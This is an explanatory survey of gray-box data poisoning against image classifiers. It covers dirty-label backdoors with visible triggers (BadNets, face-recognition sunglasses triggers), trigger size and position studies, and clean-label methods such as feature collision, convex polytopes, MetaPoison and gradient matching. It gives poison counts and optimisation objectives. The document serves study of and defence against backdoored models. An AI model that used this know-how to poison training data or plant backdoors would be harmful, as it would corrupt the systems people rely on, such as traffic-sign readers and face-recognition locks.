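# Gray-box data poisoning: what an attacker with access to part of a scraped or crowd-sourced training set can do

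## What the attacker controls and what the attacker does not know

Data poisoning is the alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Most of the later research concerns image classifiers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker can change part of the training data, often including the labels, but does not know what kind of model the victim will train on it or how they will train it.

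### How a classifier learns, and from whom

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". To build one, a developer collects labeled photographs and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

"Match" has an exact meaning here. A loss function L gives each sample a penalty, which grows with the distance between the model's prediction and the label. Write xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its label, and F(θ, x) for the prediction of a model with weights θ. Training is a search for the θ that minimises

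L(F(θ, x₁), y₁) + L(F(θ, x₂), y₂) + … + L(F(θ, xₙ), yₙ).

The training loss is a sum with one term for each sample. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", the training algorithm reduces that sample's term by moving the weights towards classifying such pictures as cats. The sum doesn't record who supplied each sample, so someone who supplies some of them can influence the weights without changing the training code.

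Strangers supply many of the training examples because the datasets are so large. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that gathering and labelling data takes more time and money than many organisations have, so they use outside sources they cannot vouch for. According to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), the Open Images dataset holds about 9 million scraped samples and the Amazon Products dataset about 233 million, many of them from unknown sources. Nobody can inspect that much material by hand. The labels often come from crowdsourcing, in which a developer gives small tasks to many people, usually for pay. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021), a study of speech recognition, notes that crowds commonly validate these datasets as well as create them, so a dishonest contributor may also be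 among the checkers.

People have already tried data poisoning outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged as "Jewish baby strollers". The group did not need to know how Google's system worked.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, knows and wants. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 271 practitioners, separates these into capability, knowledge and goal. The distinction matters here because a gray-box attacker has a fair amount of capability but very little knowledge.

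Start with capability. The victim has a dataset of n labelled samples. The attacker may alter a subset of size m = εn, replacing each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) in it with a pair of the attacker's own making. The fraction ε is the poison rate and the number m is the poison count. If the dataset holds 50,000 images and the poison rate is 1%, the attacker controls 500 images and the other 49,500 stay as they were. Training then minimises a sum with 49,500 honest terms and 500 hostile ones. (Some papers have the attacker add samples instead of replacing them. Adding 500 to 50,000 gives a share of 0.99%, so at low rates the difference hardly matters.)

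Papers usually report the poison rate, which can mislead. In the experiments of Koffas and colleagues, 80 poisoned recordings made up 0.59% of the training data in a ten-word version of the task and 0.21% in a thirty-word version, though the attacker's work was the same in both. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even at a fixed percentage, and concluded that the percentage is a poor basis for comparing attacks. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case from a 2017 face-recognition experiment, in which five poisoned samples sufficed in a training set of 600,000 images, a rate below one in 100,000. The number of poisoned samples is also the more natural unit for someone who uploads pictures and waits for a crawler, because it measures the attacker's labour, whereas the rate depends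 on how much else the victim collects.

*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes an attacker with no access to the victim's network architecture, training procedure or optimisation strategy, nor to the model's internals once training ends. How much this limits the attacker depends on the attack. Stamping a white square on a photograph requires no knowledge of the network that will be trained on it. But if the poison relies on tiny, calculated changes to pixels, the attacker needs a model to calculate them. The attacker usually trains a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim's, computes the poison against it, and hopes that the poison also works on the real one.

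### Conflicting uses of "gray-box"

Researchers have no settled name for this attacker, but they mostly agree on the two ends of the scale. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers use the case to find out how much damage an attack could do at worst. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to query the finished model. NIST uses "gray-box" for the whole range in between, as do Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences (the title is the security field's abbreviation for "systematization of knowledge").

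That would be harmless if authors then said where in the range they stood and used the word no further. But individual papers give it quite different fixed meanings:

| Work | What the gray-box attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023 | Free use of a small part of the training data | Any knowledge of the model or the training algorithm |
| Souri and colleagues, 2024 | The training set and the victim's architecture | The trained weights |
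| Li and colleagues, 2020 | A small part of the data, or else the learning algorithm | Full access to both |
| *The Eminence in Shadow*, 2025 | The task, the kind of data and a good guess at the model family | The exact architecture |

The first row comes from Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a study of backdoor triggers in image classification. Koffas and colleagues use the term in the same sense for speech. The second row comes from Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*. Their attacker is much stronger than the first because it can craft poison on the same architecture the victim will train. Li and colleagues also use "gray-box" for an attack in which the attacker has a complete trained model but none of its original data, which is close to the reverse of the first row. *The Eminence in Shadow*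 (2025) falls somewhere in between.

Other papers use "gray-box" differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts knowledge of the architecture or of a subset of the data as gray-box. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), the term means that attacker and defender convert program files into numerical features in nearly the same way. Cinà and colleagues don't use the term in their survey, and classify attacks built on partial knowledge and a surrogate model as "black-box".

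From here on, "gray-box attacker" means, as in the first row, someone who can change part of the training data but knows neither the victim's architecture nor the training procedure. Results from papers that use the term differently carry less weight here. For example, a high success rate for an attacker who knew the architecture is weak evidence that an attacker who has to guess it would succeed.

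The chosen definition does not specify how much of the remaining data the attacker can read. A Wikipedia editor can read all of Wikipedia, but someone who uploads photographs for an unknown crawler may never see another sample in the set.

### Three goals and how to measure them

Road signs make a convenient example, since poisoners with different aims could all start from the same pictures of stop signs.

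A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who adds to the training set images of stop signs with a yellow square on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but it reads a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign, so a car that relies on the model drives through.

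In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one chosen input wrong, without altering that input. For example, the model might misread one photograph of a stop sign but classify every other sign correctly, with or without stickers. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to shift the model's boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs so far that the model confuses them in general, which makes it useless to everyone.

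The difference shows up in two measures, attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Careful experimenters exclude images that already belong to that class, because the model would assign them to it without any backdoor. Targeted poisoning aims to misclassify a single input, so its success rate is the share of repeated attempts that work. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on normal inputs. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower it, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor wants to preserve it, since a drop might prompt the victim to look for a cause.

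Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran an indiscriminate attack and a backdoor side by side on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, with 8,000 images for training. For the indiscriminate attack they picked images at random and gave each a random wrong label, a method called label flipping. For the backdoor they put a white square of three by three pixels in a corner of the image and changed the label to zero. These are their results for logistic regression, one of the three simple kinds of model they tried:

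| Poison rate | Clean accuracy, label flipping | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1% | 90.1% | – |
| 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

A victim who checked only clean accuracy would notice the flipped labels but miss the backdoor. Label flipping never lowered the accuracy of the random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, by more than 0.75 percentage points on the digits. Yet the backdoor worked on every triggered test image at every poison rate, so a model that tolerates random label errors is evidently not protected against consistent ones.

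These figures show how the measures differ, but they don't support broader conclusions. The digit images are tiny, the models are not deep networks, and even the lowest poison rate is far higher than an outsider could expect to achieve in a web-scale dataset.

### Who assigns the labels

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the sample and gives it a wrong label, as with the stop sign labelled "speed limit sign". A person who looked at the image and its label together would see that the label was wrong. Label flipping is the simplest version, in which the attacker changes only the label.

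In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the sample, and the label still looks correct to a person. In an example from Souri and colleagues, an attacker imperceptibly alters photographs of dogs and leaves them labelled as dogs. A network trained on them recognises a normal dog but misclassifies the same dog when a trigger patch is added to the picture. The poisoned photographs need not contain the patch.

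Which of the two is possible depends on who assigns the labels. A hired annotator can type any label. Someone who submits files to a malware-scanning service cannot, because antivirus tools or other outside methods assign the label, as NIST notes. A clean-label attacker therefore has to poison more examples. According to Li and colleagues, the first clean-label backdoor needed poison in more than 30% of the target class. If the set of 50,000 images had ten equal classes, that would mean over 1,500 pictures, three times as many as in the earlier example. So many are needed because a correctly labelled dog already looks like a dog, and the model can classify it without relying on the trigger. Later methods make the animal harder to learn from, so that the model relies more on the trigger.

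The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against dirty-label attacks, the easier kind.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which an attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to a trained model. Stickers on a road sign can be used in either attack. An evasion attacker has to find a sticker pattern that already fools the model, while a poisoner can choose almost any pattern and use poisoned samples to train the model to respond to it. Such a backdoor attack requires access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger. Targeted and indiscriminate poisoning require access only to the training data.

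### Placement, survival and effect

The threat model assumes that the attacker controls a share of the training set, but in practice an attacker has to gain that control. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which studies text that outsiders post on web pages, therefore divides an attack into stages. These stages lead to three questions that apply to any case of poisoning.

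- **Placement:** can the attacker get the poison into a source from which the victim draws?
- **Survival:** does the poison come through collection, conversion and filtering?
- **Effect:** does a model trained on what remains behave as the attacker wanted?

The first two questions together determine the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training set. Graf and colleagues write it as the product of three probabilities: that the attacker can place the poison, that the crawler captures it once placed, and that the filters let it through once captured. An attacker who wants m poisoned samples in the final set must make about m/p attempts, where p is the inclusion probability. If p is 1%, the 500 images of the earlier example take about 50,000 attempts, as many as there are images in the whole dataset.

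The hard step differs from case to case. A hired annotator's job already provides placement, but the annotator has to worry about quality checks. On the open web, site owners decide who may post, crawler operators decide what to collect, and model developers decide what to keep, and the attacker has little direct control over any of them. Laboratory studies mostly skip these steps and begin with effect. Khan and Abusaqer put the poison into the training set themselves, as did Abad and colleagues in 2023, so the inclusion probability was 1.

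## A visible pattern and a changed label in image training sets

A dirty-label backdoor with a fixed pattern requires the least knowledge of any poisoning attack. The attacker picks some images, adds the same pattern to each, relabels them all as the target class and lets the victim train as usual. None of these steps requires a surrogate model.

Adding the pattern is a weighted average. Write x for the original image, k for the pattern and α for the pattern's opacity, a number between 0 and 1. On the pixels that the pattern covers, the poisoned image is

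αk + (1 − α)x,

and everywhere else it is still x. At α = 1 the pattern looks like an opaque sticker, and at α = 0.1 like a faint watermark.

### BadNets and the yellow sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack, using the case of a company that outsources its training and gets back a model with a backdoor. The outside firm knows the architecture and can choose the training settings, so it is much stronger than a gray-box attacker. But Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by poisoning the data, and later researchers used the same method to study weaker attackers.

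They began with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom-right corner. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to label the first digit as the second whenever the single pixel was lit. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% error of a network trained on clean data, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In a harder version, the trigger had to turn every digit into the next one up, so the network had to recognize both the digit and the trigger. That worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a large share compared with later work.

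Gu and colleagues then turned to 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. As triggers they used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks read between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average clean accuracy lay between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honest network. The average conceals a change in the target class, however. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a victim who checked each class separately might have noticed something. Finally, the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars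 were around, and took the note down afterwards.)

This evidence is indirect for a gray-box attacker because, in some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to make training converge. An outsider who only supplies data cannot change those settings.

### Why the model learns the pattern

The digit experiment also offers the simplest explanation of why the attack works. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom-right corner is dark in every unpoisoned image. Let t be the brightness of the trigger pixel, so that t = 0 in every honest image and t = 1 in every poisoned one. A linear classifier gives the target class a score of the form

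(contribution of the rest of the image) + w·t,

where w is the weight on that pixel. On honest images w·t is zero whatever the value of w, so training can raise w without adding to the loss of a single honest sample. On poisoned images, raising w reduces the loss. The other weights can't do this so cheaply, because a poisoned seven still looks like a seven and the honest sevens in the dataset hold those weights in place. So w grows until the pixel outweighs the digit, and clean accuracy stays where it was.

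Real triggers overlap with the picture, and deep networks use the same weights for many features, so the separation is rarely this clean. But the attacker still doesn't need to know the model's architecture, because the link between pattern and label is in the data, and any model that can detect the pattern can reduce its loss by using it. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a trigger as a shortcut that an attacker has added on purpose.

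A network usually learns the shortcut from trigger to label faster than it learns the clean data, though a backdoor can form without this. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relates backdoors to "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive features, such as colour or texture, in preference to complex ones, such as the shape of an animal. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks, and in every case the loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most of its tests, but the exceptions included BadNets triggers, the kind of patch described here. With these, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and the finished model still had the backdoor.

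In the trained digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) that responded to the trigger. In a trained traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

### Random and consistent label errors

If the model learns whatever predicts the label, random label errors should do much less damage than the same number of consistent ones. In the comparison by Khan and Abusaqer, whose logistic-regression results on MNIST appeared earlier, a poison rate of 5% meant altering 400 of 8,000 training images.

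Suppose first that the 400 label changes are random. About 40 of the roughly 800 sevens in the set get a wrong label. These are spread over the nine other digits, so each wrong label appears on only four or five sevens, while about 760 are still labelled "seven". Nothing in the images distinguishes the mislabelled sevens from the others, so the best prediction for a seven is still "seven". This is true even at a poison rate of 20%, when about 640 sevens are labelled correctly and each wrong label appears on about 18.

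Now suppose the attacker stamps a white square on 400 images of other digits and labels them all "zero". These images make up 5% of the dataset but 100% of the images with a white square, and what the model learns about the square depends on the second percentage.

The pattern held on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing that is harder to classify than the digits. These are the results at a poison rate of 20%:

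| Model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, label flipping | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

Across both datasets, all three models and all three poison rates, randomly flipping labels never lowered accuracy by more than 7.1 percentage points, while the backdoor always worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images. The random forest was the most accurate model on clean images and among the easiest to backdoor, so high accuracy does not show that a model is safe. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast is so large, and its cause so simple, that it is unlikely to be an accident of the setup.

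### A few dozen photographs among 600,000

A few months after BadNets, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied backdoor attacks by a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or any of the training data apart from the poison, and can add only a small number of samples. Their example is an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-recognition lock to mistake him for a colleague with more access.

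The dataset held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. A network trained on it without poison reached a clean accuracy of 97.83%. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network named the target person with a probability above 0.85. Some of their results:

| Trigger | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
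| Random pattern over the whole image, 20% opacity in training and 50% at use | 115 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, opaque | 57 | about 90% |
| Purple sunglasses, 20% opacity in training, opaque at use | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, 20% opacity in training, opaque at use | 115 | 22.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the honest network's in all of these cases.

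The figure of five in 600,000 quoted earlier comes from the first row, but those five samples were near-copies of a single photograph, and the network misidentified only that photograph and slight variations of it. This is closer to targeted poisoning than to a trigger that works on anybody's face, for which Chen and colleagues needed at least ten times as many samples. The dataset held fewer than 500 images per person on average, so although 57 extra images are a tiny share of the dataset, they would make up about a tenth of the target's pictures.

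The table also shows that the pattern can be fainter in training than at use. When the random pattern had 20% opacity in the 115 poisoned photographs, the attack worked on 1.8% of faces with the pattern at 10% opacity at use, and on 97.4% with it at 50%. An attacker can therefore keep the pattern hard to see in training images that might be inspected, and make it stronger later. Chen and colleagues say the black frames did poorly because they cover less of the face than the sunglasses and so change fewer pixels. With 577 samples, every pair of glasses they tested worked on more than 90% of faces.

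All of these triggers were digital. To test physical ones, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a real pair of sunglasses and then a real pair of reading glasses. For each friend in turn, they trained on photographs of the other four and tested on the one left out. Digitally edited images alone were not enough, so the poison also had to include real photographs. With 20 real and 20 edited images, the sunglasses worked on every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, they still failed on some photographs after 200 poisoned samples. The reading glasses were less reliable. The test used only five people and 50 photographs, but it shows that an ordinary accessory can serve as a trigger and that it works less dependably than a digital pattern.

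### Size, position, colour and poison rate

Abad and colleagues tested how much the choice of pattern matters for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and fits the gray-box definition exactly. They trained more than 10,000 backdoored models on three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The four networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The trigger was a black, white or green square in a corner or the middle of the image. Its sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the length of the image's sides, so even the largest square covered less than 1% of the image. The poison rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%.

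Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest fall, for ResNet on TinyImageNet, was from 84.0% to 81.9% at a poison rate of 2%, and in every other combination the loss stayed below one percentage point. Attack success, by contrast, ranged from almost nothing to almost everything:

- **Size** mattered most. With a black square in the bottom-right corner and a poison rate of 1%, ResNet's attack success rate went from 40% to over 90% when the side of the square grew from 6% to 8%. With a large square, the poison rate made little difference.
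- **Position** depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked in the corners and mostly failed in the middle, where they overlap with the subject. On TinyImageNet it was the other way round.
- **Colour** mattered through contrast. A black square in the corner of an MNIST digit is black on black, and the models could not learn it. On CIFAR-10, changing a small square from black to white raised GoogLeNet's attack success rate from about 10% to almost 90% in one setting.
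- **Poison rate** raised attack success in general, at the price of a slightly larger loss of clean accuracy.

Theory gives some support to the importance of size. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a simplified neuron that can learn its own features. If π is the poisoned fraction of the data and A is the distance the trigger shifts an image in the direction the neuron detects, then for small π the trigger's contribution to the neuron's decision is proportional to πA⁴. Doubling the shift therefore has the same effect as multiplying the amount of poison by sixteen. A is not the width of a square in pixels, so the formula does not predict the results of Abad and colleagues, but it suggests why a stronger pattern can compensate for having fewer poisoned samples. In the same analysis, clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. At one trigger strength, the attack succeeded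 half the time against the neuron with only about a tenth as much poison as it needed against a linear model.

Abad and colleagues also tried two subtler triggers that alter the whole image slightly. At a poison rate of 2%, one reached an attack success rate of at most 90% and the other 59%, against 99% for the plain square. At 0.5%, the subtle triggers' success rates fell to 50% and 12%. An attacker using a less visible pattern therefore had to poison more of the data.

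All these results come from transfer learning, in which the victim adapts an existing network. For three of the four networks, Abad and colleagues retrained little more than the last layer and froze the rest. The last layer can only use features that the frozen layers already extract, so it cannot learn to detect a pattern that barely affects those features. This may explain why the attack failed almost completely on AlexNet until the researchers retrained more layers. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, but they did not train any network that way.

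The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that conclusion is too general. They repeated their attacks on a second face-recognition network, VGG-Face, retraining only its last layer. A faint Hello Kitty picture, which had needed 230 samples to reach 96% on the first network, needed 1,154 to reach 93% on this one. But the random pattern needed only 11 samples to reach 99.9%. Pretrained layers evidently make some patterns harder to learn and others easier, and a gray-box attacker cannot find out in advance which.

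Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) also found that success varied in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, which compared four triggers on three pretrained networks, using CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs. They replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images, or about 2% of the whole training set for the flowers. On the flowers, a black square worked on 75% of triggered images with one network, 65% with another and 33% with the third. Wavy stripes over the whole picture did worse than the square on the flowers, but mostly better on CIFAR-10. The choice of trigger usually changed clean accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so a backdoor would not have stood out in the victim's tests, whether or not it worked.

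Truong and colleagues also varied the source of the poisoned images while keeping their number the same. The attack worked much better when the images came from all the other classes than when they came from a single class (97% against 58% for one network on CIFAR-10, and 73% against 27% for another). This fits the shortcut explanation. If every stamped picture shows a truck, both the square and the truck appear with the new label, whereas in a mixture of trucks, frogs and ships, only the square appears in every picture.

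Image triggers also work on newer and larger models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested them on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures in text. Several triggers did poorly at a poison rate of 1%, but at about 5% all of them worked consistently. However, the model's performance on normal inputs varied noticeably from trigger to trigger, so the attack was harder to hide than in the small classifiers.

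### Triggers the attacker never chose

Chen and colleagues tested whether other glasses or pictures would also set off their backdoors. The attack success rate was 0% every time, which suggests that the trigger works like a password that only the attacker knows.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, showed that the comparison is misleading. They took the position of an outsider who has the trained classifier but neither the trigger nor the training data. They made the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of each image, removing the noise from each copy before classifying it. Then they computed large changes to images that would make this steadier version err. For a poisoned classifier, the altered images contained conspicuous spots of colour, often in the colours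 of the original trigger. A person picked out such a spot, and the researchers pasted it, or a patch of the same colour, onto other images as a new trigger.

The new triggers often worked better than the attacker's original. On a classifier with five ImageNet classes, the best new trigger had an attack success rate of 89.2%, against 72.6% for the original. A new trigger beat the original on each of the six poisoned classifiers in the main comparison, which covered three ways of planting the backdoor. Patches made by the same procedure caused few errors on clean classifiers, so the weakness came from the poisoning. In a user study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method to sort classifiers into poisoned and clean, and were right 89% of the time.

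The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues tried a handful of wrong patterns, while Sun and colleagues searched for ones that would work. A classifier converts an image into a list of internal features, then uses those features to assign a class. The original trigger moves images into a region of the feature space that the classifier assigns to the target class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes how a search like Sun's finds other changes that can move an image into the same region. The model has learned to detect patterns roughly like the yellow square, rather than only the exact square.

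This is a drawback for the attacker, since anyone who obtains the model can discover or exploit the backdoor. But Sun and colleagues tested only patches, and their method does not carry over directly to triggers that blend into the whole image or warp it.

### What the attack requires

As with any backdoor, the trigger has to appear again when the model is in use. The insider has to wear the right sunglasses in front of the face-recognition lock's camera, and somebody has to put the sticker on the stop sign.

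Wrong labels reveal the poison only if someone checks them. Truong and colleagues point out that even an obvious pattern may go unnoticed at a low poison rate if the dataset is too big to inspect by hand. Simple automatic checks can miss the poison too. Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of images that differed most from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned samples in the two attacks they tested. Counting the images per person would have revealed little, because the counts were already very uneven. Truong and colleagues weakened most of their backdoors by training the poisoned model a little longer on clean images.

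Above all, the attacker must control the labels. The two 2017 attacks and the later comparisons of trigger designs all depend on mislabeling images, such as labeling a seven as a zero or one person as another. An attacker who can't change labels needs a backdoor that works with correct ones.

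## Correctly labelled poison images left for a crawler to collect

An attacker who posts pictures online and waits for a crawler to collect them can only use correctly labelled pictures. Most of the research on this attacker concerns targeted poisoning. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a bird, the target image, as a dog. An attacker who controlled the labels could submit that photograph labelled "dog" and let the model memorise it. This attacker instead posts pictures of dogs, slightly altered so that training on them makes the model misclassify the bird. The studies below assume that the crawler has already collected these pictures.

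### Feature collision

Write φ(x) for the features of an image x, the list of numbers that a classifier's last layer uses to assign a class. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this gap. It starts from the target image t and an ordinary picture b of the attacker's chosen class, and searches for the poison image p that minimises

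‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The first term measures how far the poison is from the target in features, and the second measures how far it is from the ordinary picture b in pixels. A larger β keeps the poison closer to b. The search alternates between a small step towards the target's features and a small step back towards the pixels of b. The resulting picture looks like a dog to a person, but its features are almost the same as the bird's.

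A labeller labels the poison image "dog", and training moves the class boundary until the image lies on the "dog" side. The target lies at nearly the same point in feature space, so it ends up on that side too, although it never appeared in the training data.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on transfer learning in which the victim retrains only the last layer. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 pictures of each. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poison image. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

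This setting suited the attack unusually well. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could always fit the poison. The attacker also had the victim's frozen layers and could compute φ exactly. Many developers build on the same few public networks, so a gray-box attacker may guess the right one but cannot count on it.

If the victim retrains every layer, φ changes during training. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a poisoned frog and a target aeroplane from CIFAR-10. The attack failed because the early layers adjusted until the frog's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the target's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. They then made about 50 poison images from different base pictures and blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. That raised the success rate to about 60% when the target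 was a bird and the poison images were dogs. The attack worked more often on unusual targets. It succeeded on 70% of aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with little confidence, compared with 53% of aeroplanes picked at random.

### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know φ can compute the poison on a surrogate model, but two images that collide in the surrogate's features may lie far apart in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore looked for a looser condition. They made several poison images p₁, …, pₖ and required only that the target's features be a weighted average of theirs:

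φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + cₖφ(pₖ), where no cⱼ is negative and c₁ + … + cₖ = 1.

The points that satisfy this form a convex polytope, a solid shape with the poison images at its corners. With three poison images, it is a triangle. The last layer divides feature space with flat boundaries, so the region it assigns to "dog" contains every point between any two of its points. If all the corners are in that region, so is everything inside the shape, including the target.

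Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the shape, some last layer classifies every poison image as the attacker wants and still classifies the target correctly. So no looser condition is certain to work for an attacker who cannot predict the last layer.

In practice, this attack tolerates more error than feature collision, because the target can land anywhere in a region of the victim's feature space rather than almost on top of a poison image. Zhu and colleagues fitted the condition on 18 surrogate models at once, three from each of six architectures. At every step they also randomly switched off some of each surrogate's neurons, a technique called dropout, so that the 18 networks stood in for a much larger variety.

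Zhu and colleagues tested the poison on victim networks that retrained only their last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They poisoned five ship images, a rate of 1%, to get a chosen frog image classified as a ship. They tried 50 frogs, one at a time, on eight victims, two of which had architectures not used in the surrogates. The polytope attack succeeded about 50% of the time or more on most victims, while feature collision, computed on the same surrogates, never succeeded more than half the time. They chose the victims' training settings so that the last layer fitted all 500 images very closely, a condition the attack relies on.

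The attack was again much harder when the victim retrained every layer. A polytope in only the last layer's features almost always failed. When Zhu and colleagues imposed the polytope condition at several depths of the network, success rose above 60% on victims whose architecture was among the surrogates. The attack remained very difficult on GoogLeNet, whose design was less like the surrogates'.

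### Steering the training itself

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights, so there is no finished φ for the attacker to exploit. The attacker then has to solve a problem with two levels. Let δ be the changes to the poison images and θ(δ) the weights that the victim's training produces from a dataset containing them. In the notation used earlier, the attacker wants the δ that minimises

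L(F(θ(δ), t), y′),

the loss on the target image t when y′ is the attacker's wrong label for it. Computing this exactly would mean repeating the whole training run after every small change to δ.

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) approximated the effect of full training by simulating two training steps on data that included the poison. They measured the loss on the target after those steps and adjusted the poison to lower that loss. Poison made on a single network worked only on that network at that stage of training, so they used 24 surrogates at different stages and restarted each from new random weights when it finished training.

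The result was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 images, a tenth of the class they came from. The attack worked in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision, which the researchers tried on one pair of classes, never worked.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method, which does without the simulated steps. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Let g(t) be the gradient that the target would contribute if it were in the training set with the wrong label, and let g(p) be the combined gradient of the correctly labelled poison images. The attacker alters the poison images to minimise

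1 − (g(t) · g(p)) / (‖g(t)‖ ‖g(p)‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When the gradients are aligned, each step that improves the network's performance on the poisoned dog images also changes the weights much as training on the bird image with the label "dog" would.

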